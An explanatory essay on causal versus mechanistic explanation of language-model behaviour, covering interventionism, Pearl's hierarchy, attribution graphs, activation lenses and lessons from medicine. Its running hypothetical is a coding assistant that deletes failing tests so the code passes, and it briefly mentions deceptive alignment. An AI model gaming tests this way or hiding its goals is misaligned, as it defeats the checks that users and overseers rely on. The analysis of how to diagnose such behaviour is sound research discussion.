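# Explaining and governing AI behaviour that cannot be fully interpreted

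## What a causal explanation of model behaviour is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time. Companies use these models to answer customers, write software and operate other programs. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process sets. For most behaviours, engineers cannot find the reason by inspecting the weights. When a model does something unwanted, its developer therefore often knows what happened but not why, and still has to decide whether to release, repair or withdraw the model.

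A causal explanation of a model's behaviour is a claim that changing a named factor, such as a sentence in the instructions or a kind of training example, would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim can be true even if nobody knows the steps in between. The developer could instead wait for full interpretability, meaning an account of the network's inner workings complete enough to predict everything important the model will do. That wait may be long, because researchers can so far reverse-engineer only a little of any large model.

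In a hypothetical case, a company sells a coding assistant built on a language model. When a customer tells the assistant to fix a program so that it passes its tests, the assistant sometimes deletes the failing tests. Nobody at the company can find the reason in the model's weights, and the next release is due on Friday.

### Behaviour as a rate

In the first stage of training, the network reads a very large body of text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers and with rewards. In reward training, a scoring procedure rates the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weights usually stay fixed after training. When a user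 sends a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Because of that draw, the same prompt can lead the assistant to delete the tests in one run and repair the program in the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that commercial interfaces still give varying answers when the "temperature" is set to zero, which should remove the variation by making the software always take the most likely token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces some of the variation to the number and version of the processors and to how many requests they handle together; in models that write out their reasoning first, a rounding difference in an early token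 can lead to a different line of reasoning.

"The assistant deletes tests" is shorthand for a frequency, say 11 runs in 100 on a given mix of tasks. At that rate, a single rerun will show no deleted tests 89% of the time, even if the engineers have fixed nothing. They need to find something that changes that frequency.

### Woodward's interventionism

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist view of causation suits this situation best. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Atmospheric pressure drives both the barometer's reading and the weather, so the reading falls before a storm, but moving the dial by hand does not change the weather.

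An intervention in this sense is a change to X that can alter Y only through X. It doesn't have to be intended, so a natural process with the right causal history also qualifies. Developers intervene deliberately, by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed as far as possible. Woodward and Hitchcock put four conditions on any intervention. Suppose the engineers suspect the sentence "make all tests pass" in the assistant's instructions.

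- They must control the sentence completely, so that nothing else decides whether it appears.
- Removing it must not affect deletions by some other route, as it would if the removal also left the assistant without a clear task. Drug trials meet the same trouble when patients recover because they received a pill, whatever was in it.
- Whatever leads the engineers to remove the sentence must not itself bear on deletions. If they remove it only from easy tasks, the experiment is worthless.
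- The other causes of deletion, such as the model version and the files within its reach, have to stay as they were.

Critics have long objected that this is circular, since it defines causation through interventions and interventions through causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the view cannot reduce causal talk to anything non-causal, but denies that the circle is vicious. To check the four conditions, an engineer needs to know how the change was made and what else influences deletions, but she doesn't need to know already whether the sentence causes them. Every causal account therefore depends on some causal assumptions about the experiment behind it, and somebody has to defend those too.

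The view also counts omissions as causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering it would have changed the outcome. Theories that require a continuous physical process between cause and effect exclude such cases. Counting omissions as causes is useful for explaining model behaviour, because many plausible diagnoses are that something was missing, such as a warning from the prompt or a kind of example from the training data.

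### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. His table *3 layer causal hierarchy* pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns what we can infer about Y from observing X, written P(Y | X). Intervention concerns what happens to Y when someone sets X, written P(Y | do(X)). The "do" means that X's value was set from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. Counterfactuals concern what Y would have been in a case that has already happened, had X been different. "Will aspirin cure my headache?" is a question about intervention, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question.

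The first two levels can give very different answers. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 runs of the coding assistant, grouped by whether the customer wrote "urgent".

| Tasks | Runs with "urgent" | Deletions | Runs without "urgent" | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Easy | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 82 (16.4%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

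In the logs, P(deletion | "urgent") is 16.4% and P(deletion | no "urgent") is 5.6%. An engineer who sees only the table's bottom row will want to remove the word from every prompt. Suppose she instead reruns the same 1,000 tasks and tosses a coin to decide whether each prompt includes the word. Task difficulty is then unrelated to the word, so P(deletion | do("urgent")) and P(deletion | do(no "urgent")) are both 11%, halfway between the 20% rate for hard tasks and the 2% rate for easy ones, and removing the word would not reduce deletions. Difficulty is a confounder, a factor that varied along with the intended one and explains the result. It is visible in the table because each kind of task has its own row. Real logs rarely record every confounder, but the coin toss works even against those that nobody thought to record.

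The size of a causal effect is the difference between the average outcomes under two settings:

E[Y | do(X = x), B] − E[Y | do(X = x′), B]

If Y is 1 when the assistant deletes tests and 0 otherwise, the effect of "urgent" on Y is 11% minus 11%, or zero. B stands for the background: this model version, this mix of tasks, these tools. An explanation should state B, which is easy to leave out, because the same change can have a different effect against another background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) uses Hooke's law, which a spring obeys until someone stretches it too far, to show that a causal generalisation can be true and still hold over only a narrow range of interventions. The scope of a causal account is the set of models, versions and conditions for which someone has shown it to hold.

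The Causal Hierarchy Theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined, unless the investigator adds assumptions about how the system works. The engineer could not have settled the question about the word "urgent" by collecting more logs of the same kind.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the three levels to a model's refusal of harmful requests. Suppose a researcher can predict refusals from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. This is association, and it shows only that information about refusal is present at that point in the network. An earlier stage could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If the researcher overwrites the activations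 and the refusal rate changes, she has shown that the intervention has an effect under the conditions she tested. She has not yet found *the* mechanism of refusal, or shown that the effect will survive a new kind of attack. At the third level, she would take one prompt that got past the model's defences and ask which change to the activations would have produced a refusal. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often describe evidence from one level as if it came from a higher one, and they connect this with interventions that appear effective on a benchmark and then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

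### Mechanisms, causes and test scores

A mechanistic explanation goes further than a causal one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosophers' definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. For a neural network, a mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts compute a behaviour, and how. In the standard example from medicine, a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without establishing how the drug works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Philosophers dispute whether the causal claim is secure when the mechanism is unknown, but a claim about the mechanism is a separate claim that needs different evidence.

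Detail alone does not make an explanation useful, either. Every operation inside a network can be inspected, but researchers at the Stanford AI Lab remark that someone could walk through all of them and still be unable to answer the question "Is it safe to deploy?"

Performance evidence differs from both. A buyer can learn from a test score how often the assistant succeeded on the test tasks, but not what would make it fail. The Stanford AI Lab researchers give a small example of what even a perfect score doesn't show. A network adds three numbers and never makes a mistake, and they want to know whether it adds the first two and then adds the third. They run it on 1, 3, 5 (answer 9) and then on 4, 5, 6 (answer 15). During the second run, they record the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers, which should be 9. They then repeat the first run, replacing its activations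 with the recorded ones. If their guess is right, the network will now answer 14, because it is adding 9 and 5. If the network passes this test on all inputs, the researchers have located the intermediate sum. They report that some networks with perfect scores fail tests of this kind because they don't follow the steps the researchers had in mind. Someone relying on those steps to carry over to unfamiliar inputs would learn of the problem from the substitution test, not from the score.

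Behavioural experiments can rule out a cause without looking inside the model, as the coin-toss experiment above did. Williams and colleagues object to treating "behavioural" methods as inferior to "mechanistic" ones, because well-designed experiments on behaviour also narrow down what the mechanism could be by probing edge cases and mapping the pattern of breakdowns.

### Where one can intervene

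An investigator can change the model's input, its training, or its internal state while it runs. Each kind of change lets the investigator answer a different question about the deleted tests.

| What the investigator changes | In the coding case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and environment | Remove "make all tests pass"; make the test files read-only | Why this output, in this situation? |
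| Training data and rewards | Retrain without the reward for passing tests | Why does the model have this disposition at all? |
| Activations | Overwrite or shift an internal signal that seems to track "tests failing" | Through what internal route does the behaviour arise? |

These answers are compatible. Suppose that removing the sentence from the prompt cuts deletions from 11% to 3%, and that retraining without the reward cuts them to 1% even with the sentence left in. The sentence and the reward are then both causes, and there is no point arguing over which is the "real" one. They differ in who can act on them. A customer can edit a prompt the same day, but only the developer can retrain the model, which costs far more and may have unwanted effects on other behaviour. Editing the prompt, however, leaves the underlying disposition in place, so another prompt could trigger it.

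Changing a cause can have no visible effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cause that works along two routes that cancel out, so changing it leaves the outcome the same. Biologists face a related problem when they switch off one set of genes and another set takes over. They solve it by keeping the backup genes inactive while they vary the gene they are studying. An engineer who disables one part of a network and sees no change in deletions therefore can't conclude that the part was inactive, because another part may have taken over its function.

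### The cause of one event and the cause of a tendency

The causes discussed so far affect how often a behaviour occurs. But a customer who lost her tests on Tuesday wants to know whether the sentence in the instructions caused *that* deletion. Statisticians call the general question one about the effects of causes and the single-case question one about the causes of effects. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) shows how much the two questions differ, even with perfect data.

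Their example is Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and recovered within half an hour. A flawless trial has shown that 30% of patients recover in that time with aspirin and 12% without. If Ann is comparable to those patients, this result settles whether she should take aspirin next time, but not whether it cured her this time, because nobody can observe how she would have felt without it. Of every 100 such patients, 30 recover with aspirin, and at most 12 of those 30 would have recovered anyway, so aspirin made the difference for at least 18 of the 30, or 60%. It may have made the difference for all 30, if the 12 who would recover untreated are different people. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60% and 100%, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range.

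In general, the lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the rate with the cause divided by the rate without it. If RR exceeds 2, the cause more likely than not produced the effect in a single case. Dawid and colleagues warn that an RR below 2 does not show that the cause probably did not produce the effect. For the coding assistant, rates of 11% with the sentence and 3% without it imply a probability of at least 73% that the sentence caused Tuesday's deletion, provided that Tuesday's task resembled those in the experiment. Without some such assumption, neither an experiment alone nor logs alone can limit this probability. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) proves that the two combined can.

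An average can also mislead about single cases by hiding effects that cancel out. The word "urgent" left the deletion rate at 11%, but it might have triggered deletions in some runs and prevented them in as many others. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) states that knowing the average effect is not enough to say what caused a given outcome.

The chance element in a language model's run, unlike that in a headache, consists of random numbers that an investigator can try to hold fixed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one method. The software adds a random number to the network's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a suitable distribution, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Reusing the same numbers with an altered prompt then gives the text that the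 same run would have produced from that prompt. If nobody saved the numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to infer plausible ones from the text.

However, other ways of turning random numbers into tokens yield the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the conclusion depends partly on a modelling choice. The method used here keeps a token unless the altered prompt makes some other token more likely relative to it, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model produced. This biases the result towards concluding that the original behaviour would have happened anyway.

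Someone also has to choose what to compare the actual event with. Dawid and colleagues give the example of American authorities suing tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. A possible defence was that smokers die early and so save the health services money. Courts usually refused to hear it and, as a matter of policy, compared the actual world with one in which people live just as long and in better health. The customer with the missing tests faces a similar choice. She could compare Tuesday's run with one in which the sentence was absent, or with one in which it read "make all tests pass without changing them". The sentence may count as the cause in one comparison but not the other.

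## How much of a model can be explained mechanistically today

If engineers could trace every deleted test through the network's internal steps, they would have less need for randomised experiments. Researchers can do something like this for some behaviours of some models. The more often they succeed, and the more reliable their results are, the less is left for causal accounts to explain.

### Tracing one answer through a network

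*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model from Anthropic. Most of the model's neurons, the small units that each compute one number, respond to several unrelated things, so a list of the active ones tells a reader very little. The researchers therefore trained a second network to stand in for the neurons of the first. It has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas, or words that rhyme with "grab it". Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

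The stand-in does not reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves from one word to another, without trying to explain them. To build an attribution graph, they then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer, drop the weak links, and group related features by hand.

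Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the pairing or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas step.

The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

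Some effects in these tests are guaranteed to match the graph because the procedure holds features in the earlier layers at fixed values. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's answer, which the procedure cannot guarantee.

### What "a quarter of prompts" means

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because they chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, and they say that the share is hard to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms, so the estimate doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of the model.

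Their work on poetry shows how hard it is to interpret a failure to find features. Before Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, features for a possible rhyme word were often already active, and suppressing the feature for "rabbit" made the model write a line that ended in "habit" instead. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model did not plan ahead or the stand-in model had no feature for the planned word.

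Explaining why a coding assistant deleted tests is harder than explaining how a model chose a rhyme. A graph explains only one output in one context. The assistant may write thousands of tokens before it deletes a file, and the engineer would first have to guess which of them mattered. An experienced reader then needs one or two hours to understand a graph in outline, and more time to test that understanding.

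Finding no harmful mechanism in a model is only weak evidence that it is safe, because current methods can miss a lot. Lindsey and colleagues warn that theirs would quite likely miss the computation that matters. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant contains a harmful mechanism, and has a hypothetical tool that would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool reveals nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%.

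### Reading activations as words

Two newer tools from Anthropic's researchers translate activations into words instead of tracing steps. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text probably carried much of the information.

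Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a cheaper method that they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They take an activation h at layer ℓ and token position t, and calculate how a tiny change in it would shift the network's final layer at that position and at every later position t′. They average this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts:

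J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that normally converts the final layer into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. The averaging in J_ℓ separates a general disposition to say a word from its use in one particular prompt. For instance, when a model reads code with a bug, the lens can show that the model has registered the bug before it writes anything.

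The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's information becomes available to many processes at once. The Spanish experiment shows why the researchers drew the comparison. They had a model read a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but something outside the J-space kept its own writing in Spanish.

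Most of the network's activity lies outside the J-space. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activations. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

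Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. The lens lists single tokens, so it can miss a plan whose central idea has no one-word name. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space, because well-practised computations bypass it, and they suspect that a bad behaviour could bypass it too if training had reinforced it enough. This last gap is serious for the coding company, because a reward for passing tests could make deletion practised enough to bypass the J-space.

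Natural language autoencoders can express phrases and relationships that the J-lens cannot, but they take much more compute to run and are more likely to describe things that are not in the activation.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for the same external commentary. He distinguishes finding the variables a network stores from finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the J-lens does the first. So an engineer might see "cheat" in the readout just before a deletion and still not know what put it there. Nanda expects the lens to suggest hypotheses but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and adds that hardly any existing technique does better.

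The tools of 2026 let researchers read more of what a model is processing, but they don't raise the share of prompts for which anyone can trace the model's steps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that methods for explaining models still lag behind what the models can do. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

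### Many explanations for one network

A mechanism that passes every test may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this on networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. In its main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

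They began by listing every circuit, meaning every subnetwork that connects inputs to output, and running each one on its own. Eighty-five computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 readings on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be running. They checked each place with the kind of substitution test the Stanford researchers used on the sum of three numbers. Both algorithms scored perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

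Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. A perfect score on the substitution test does not show which algorithm the network uses. Similarly, in the three-number case, a network that passes on all inputs behaves as if it held the intermediate sum at that point, but some other algorithm might also have passed.

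When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had a unique circuit interpretation. If anything, these counts are too low, because checking the larger circuits was impractical. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

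This finding may not apply to language models, which are vastly larger, have a different design and learn from text. It is somewhat encouraging that a network had fewer valid explanations when it had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. But the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in language models, but think anyone who expects this has to show why it would.

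### The cost of searching

The XOR network has 18 connections, and therefore 2^18, or 262,144, subsets of them. Each extra connection doubles that number, and a network with 300 connections has more subsets than the observable universe has atoms. A language model has billions of connections, so nobody will ever list its circuits.

A cleverer search might find a circuit without checking every candidate, as a route planner finds a good route without trying every road. But Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that, even for simple feed-forward networks, many versions of this search are intractable, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Accepting an approximate answer often does not help. They also identified more modest questions about circuits that an algorithm can answer efficiently.

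These results concern the worst case. Airline crew scheduling is also intractable in general, but airlines do it every day because real timetables are rarely the hardest ones and a good schedule is enough. Trained networks may likewise have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find than those of an arbitrary network. The proofs therefore don't show that researchers will fail on any particular model, but they do mean that researchers have to rely on shortcuts that come without a guarantee. A shortcut that finds one circuit also doesn't show how many others would have worked equally well.

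### Findings where there is nothing to find

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 1,000 tests where there is no real effect will produce about 50 false positives.

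In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) believe that research on neural networks has a similar problem, with deeper causes. To demonstrate the problem, they gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs that it distinguished praise from complaint. Several patterns in the activations correlated with the reviewers' sentiment. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the activations, also did better than chance.

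Even a network with random weights passes on information about the words it receives, so a probe can learn to detect "awful" whether or not the network uses it. The paper also cites earlier studies in which other methods gave plausible results on such networks.

| Method | What it produced on a random network |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output most | Maps that still looked plausible |
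| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features | Features that seemed interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | Several incompatible circuits, in toy networks |
| Causal abstraction, which matches a network to an algorithm through substitution tests | A match; there is a proof that existing methods can produce one in general |

The critique is most damaging to claims that rest on how sensible a feature or diagram looks. It does not show that findings about trained networks are false. The Dallas experiment, for example, would be hard to dismiss as a dead-salmon artefact, because a random network does not answer "Austin", so nobody could change that answer to "Sacramento".

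As a first remedy, researchers should run a control by applying the same method to a network of the same design with random weights, and believe a finding only if it is clearly stronger than what the random network produces. When Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, it removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. They still call the control a very low bar, because a finding can pass it and be one of thousands that fit equally well.

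Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state in advance which causal questions q the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation e are admissible, and how to measure an error D. The quality of an explanation is then its expected error over those questions:

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

Here q(C) is the true answer for the network C, and S_e(q) is the explanation's answer. If a single explanation has the lowest expected error, a researcher with enough data can in principle identify it. If many are tied, more data of the same kind will not distinguish them, and the researcher should report that uncertainty, as clinical researchers report confidence intervals.

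By this standard, it is well-posed to ask how often a model succeeds on a given set of tasks, or how much its output changes if someone overwrites a particular component, because each question has one correct answer. The question of whether the mechanism sits in that component may have no single answer, because a parallel route might be sufficient by itself.

### Full understanding or useful tools

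Interpretability researchers disagree about what to do here. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models and instead work on specific safety problems, judging its methods by measurable results. It called this approach pragmatic interpretability. In line with this approach, Nanda wants to use the J-lens when auditing Google's Gemini models and expects it to be moderately useful, although he regards it as a crude approximation of what the model is doing.

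Earlier that year, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had gone further, arguing that years of work on mechanisms had produced little of practical value and that the aim itself was mistaken, because complex systems such as brains and the weather do not reduce to a short list of parts. They would rather study broad patterns in a network's activity from the top down. The Haiku research lends some support to their premise. Its most consistent finding was how complicated the model's responses are, even in simple contexts. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully.

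Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, responded to the pragmatic turn by defending the pursuit of full understanding. He argues that the field is making steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model, and that reports of its failure are premature. The strongest reason for persisting is that a tool built for a known problem may not help with an unknown one. Barez and colleagues give the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. Behavioural tests alone might never expose this. Christopher Potts, one of the Stanford researchers behind the three-number test, has also defended interpretability against its sceptics. Tests like his are a fair answer to the charge that mechanistic explanations are only stories, because a proposed mechanism can fail them.

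The XOR result is a bigger problem for people who want to know what the network is really computing than for pragmatists. A pragmatist can accept any of the 45,543 explanations that correctly predicts what will happen when somebody intervenes on the network. Finding out what the network is really computing requires stricter criteria that rule out nearly all of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Nobody has shown that this would work for a large model.

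The two sides also make different predictions. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, faithful descriptions of large models will remain too big for anyone to use, however good the tools become. Gao's position implies that circuits will keep shrinking without losing accuracy, and that methods that work on small models will also work on large ones. The DeepMind team is betting that partial tools will outperform simpler methods on particular safety tasks in the meantime. Their prediction is the easiest to check, because the test requires only a task with a known answer and a simpler method for comparison.

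## Whether a cause can be established without a known mechanism

Doctors have long had to decide whether to trust treatments that nobody could explain, and philosophers of medicine still disagree about when doctors should. The coding company has the same problem. Its engineers may find that removing a sentence from the prompt cuts deletions from 11% to 3%, but never learn how this happens inside the network.

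### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to show that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for confounders, and that some mechanism explains the correlation. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), Williamson stresses that researchers need to show that such a mechanism exists but don't need to know its details.

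Evidence about mechanisms helps to rule out other explanations of a correlation, such as a confounder, chance, or staff treating or measuring one group of patients differently. Williamson gives the example of mobile phones, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer assessed as a possible cause of cancer. The largest study and a large Swedish study had both linked the heaviest use to certain cancers. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation and did not consider causation established.

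The thesis includes the word "normally" partly because some causes are omissions, such as the gardener's failure to water a plant, and no physical process connects an omission to its effect.

Here, a claim is established when researchers are confident enough in it to use it as evidence for other claims, and don't expect new findings to overturn it. Williamson distinguishes this from acting on a claim as a precaution, which can be sensible on weaker evidence when the action has little downside or delay is dangerous. The engineers could delete the suspect sentence before Friday's release on little more than a hunch, but they would need much better evidence to tell customers that they had found the cause.

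A language model easily meets the requirement that some mechanism exist, because a prompt can affect the model's output only through the network's computations and the software around it. If a properly randomised experiment shows that a sentence changes the deletion rate, some chain of operations must connect the two. The thesis therefore does not rule out causal accounts of models whose workings nobody understands. How much the details of the mechanism would add to such accounts is still disputed.

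### From rats to people

The details of the mechanism matter most when somebody wants to apply a causal claim to a new population. Clinical trials often leave out people who are very old, very ill or pregnant, and doctors then have to decide whether to give them the drug. The gap between the population studied and the population of interest is wider for suspected poisons, because researchers can experiment on rats but not on people.

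IARC has used knowledge of mechanisms to judge whether chemicals that cause cancer in animals also do so in humans. For benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke and soot, the agency found no human studies that measured both exposure and the relevant cancers. But it had excellent animal experiments, a detailed account of how the chemical causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that the human mechanisms are similar, so it concluded that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in people. D-limonene, found in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats, but the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have, so the agency did not extend the finding to humans.

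Such judgements can change as knowledge of the mechanism improves. By 1982 researchers had established that DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, causes cancer in animals. IARC lowered its rating for humans in 2000, when evidence suggested that liver tumours in rodents arose through a mechanism that did not apply to people. By 2011 researchers had found further pathways, some of which did apply to people, and the agency raised the rating again.

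Finding the same mechanism in both populations is not enough either, because something else may counteract it in one of them. In the 1930s the pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow had compelling evidence that dietary cholesterol damages rabbits' arteries and that the mechanism responsible also occurs in humans. But rats and several other animals that are not strict plant-eaters did not show the effect, which suggested that some other process in their bodies masked it, and humans might have had that process too.

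This reasoning looks circular, because researchers seem to need to know how the cause works in people before they can say that people resemble rats in the ways that matter. Williamson answers that they can compare the mechanisms, especially at the stages where the two species are most likely to differ, without having shown that the chemical causes cancer in people. They may not even need the details, since they can sometimes infer that mechanisms are similar because two species share an ancestor or because an effect has appeared in many different populations.

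### Smoking and lung cancer

The best-known counterexample to the Russo–Williamson thesis is smoking. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, points out that Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, after considering whether a common cause might explain the correlation. The College also suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. Scientists still had only a plausible mechanism in 1976, when the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a major study of smokers' deaths.

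The "black box stance" is the philosopher Alex Broadbent's name for the view that epidemiologists can and should infer causes from their data without worrying about mechanisms. He thinks waiting until somebody has identified the mechanism is bad method. Finding a mechanism can help confirm a causal hypothesis, but in his view other evidence can confirm it solidly long before that. He allows that a general causal claim may imply that some mechanism exists.

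Defenders of the thesis could reject the example by arguing that the causal claim had not been established, because a genetic predisposition might have led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Wilde is unconvinced, because the measures that the Royal College suggested could have wasted money and public trust if smoking were harmless, and so would have been inappropriate unless the claim was established. Defenders could also argue that the studies of smokers had themselves established that a mechanism existed. Wilde replies that studies comparing smokers with non-smokers reveal so little about what happens in the lungs that they can make a mechanism plausible but cannot establish that one exists.

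The philosopher Donald Gillies therefore proposes a weaker thesis, which requires only a plausible mechanism, meaning one supported by general background knowledge and not just by a good story. In 1976, for example, scientists knew that cigarette smoke contains many chemicals, that some were likely to reach the lungs, and that certain chemicals can start tumours.

Wilde tries to keep both versions, suggesting that researchers can establish a causal claim when a mechanism is merely plausible, and that doing so also establishes that a mechanism exists, because the causal claim implies it. One objection is that researchers then seem to gain evidence of a mechanism without having looked for any. Wilde answers that established theories often go beyond the evidence that supported them, but offers the proposal only as a possible solution. For someone who has to act, the useful part is the lower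 requirement that a mechanism be plausible, which randomised experiments on a language model easily meet.

### Mechanisms that misled doctors

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) argues that well-controlled comparative studies alone can be enough to establish a cause, and that reasoning from mechanisms has often done harm. His most instructive case is hormone replacement therapy. Several studies found that women who took oestrogen had less heart disease than women who did not. Biologists could explain this, since oestrogen seemed to lower fats in the blood, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. But in 2002 a large randomised trial suggested that women on the therapy were more likely to die of heart disease, among other causes.

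The earlier data had already shown that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. No effect of oestrogen on the arteries could explain this, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Some researchers now think the therapy protects women in their fifties and harms older ones. Even so, a correlation and a plausible mechanism had supported each other, and doctors had widely prescribed the therapy to women it probably harmed.

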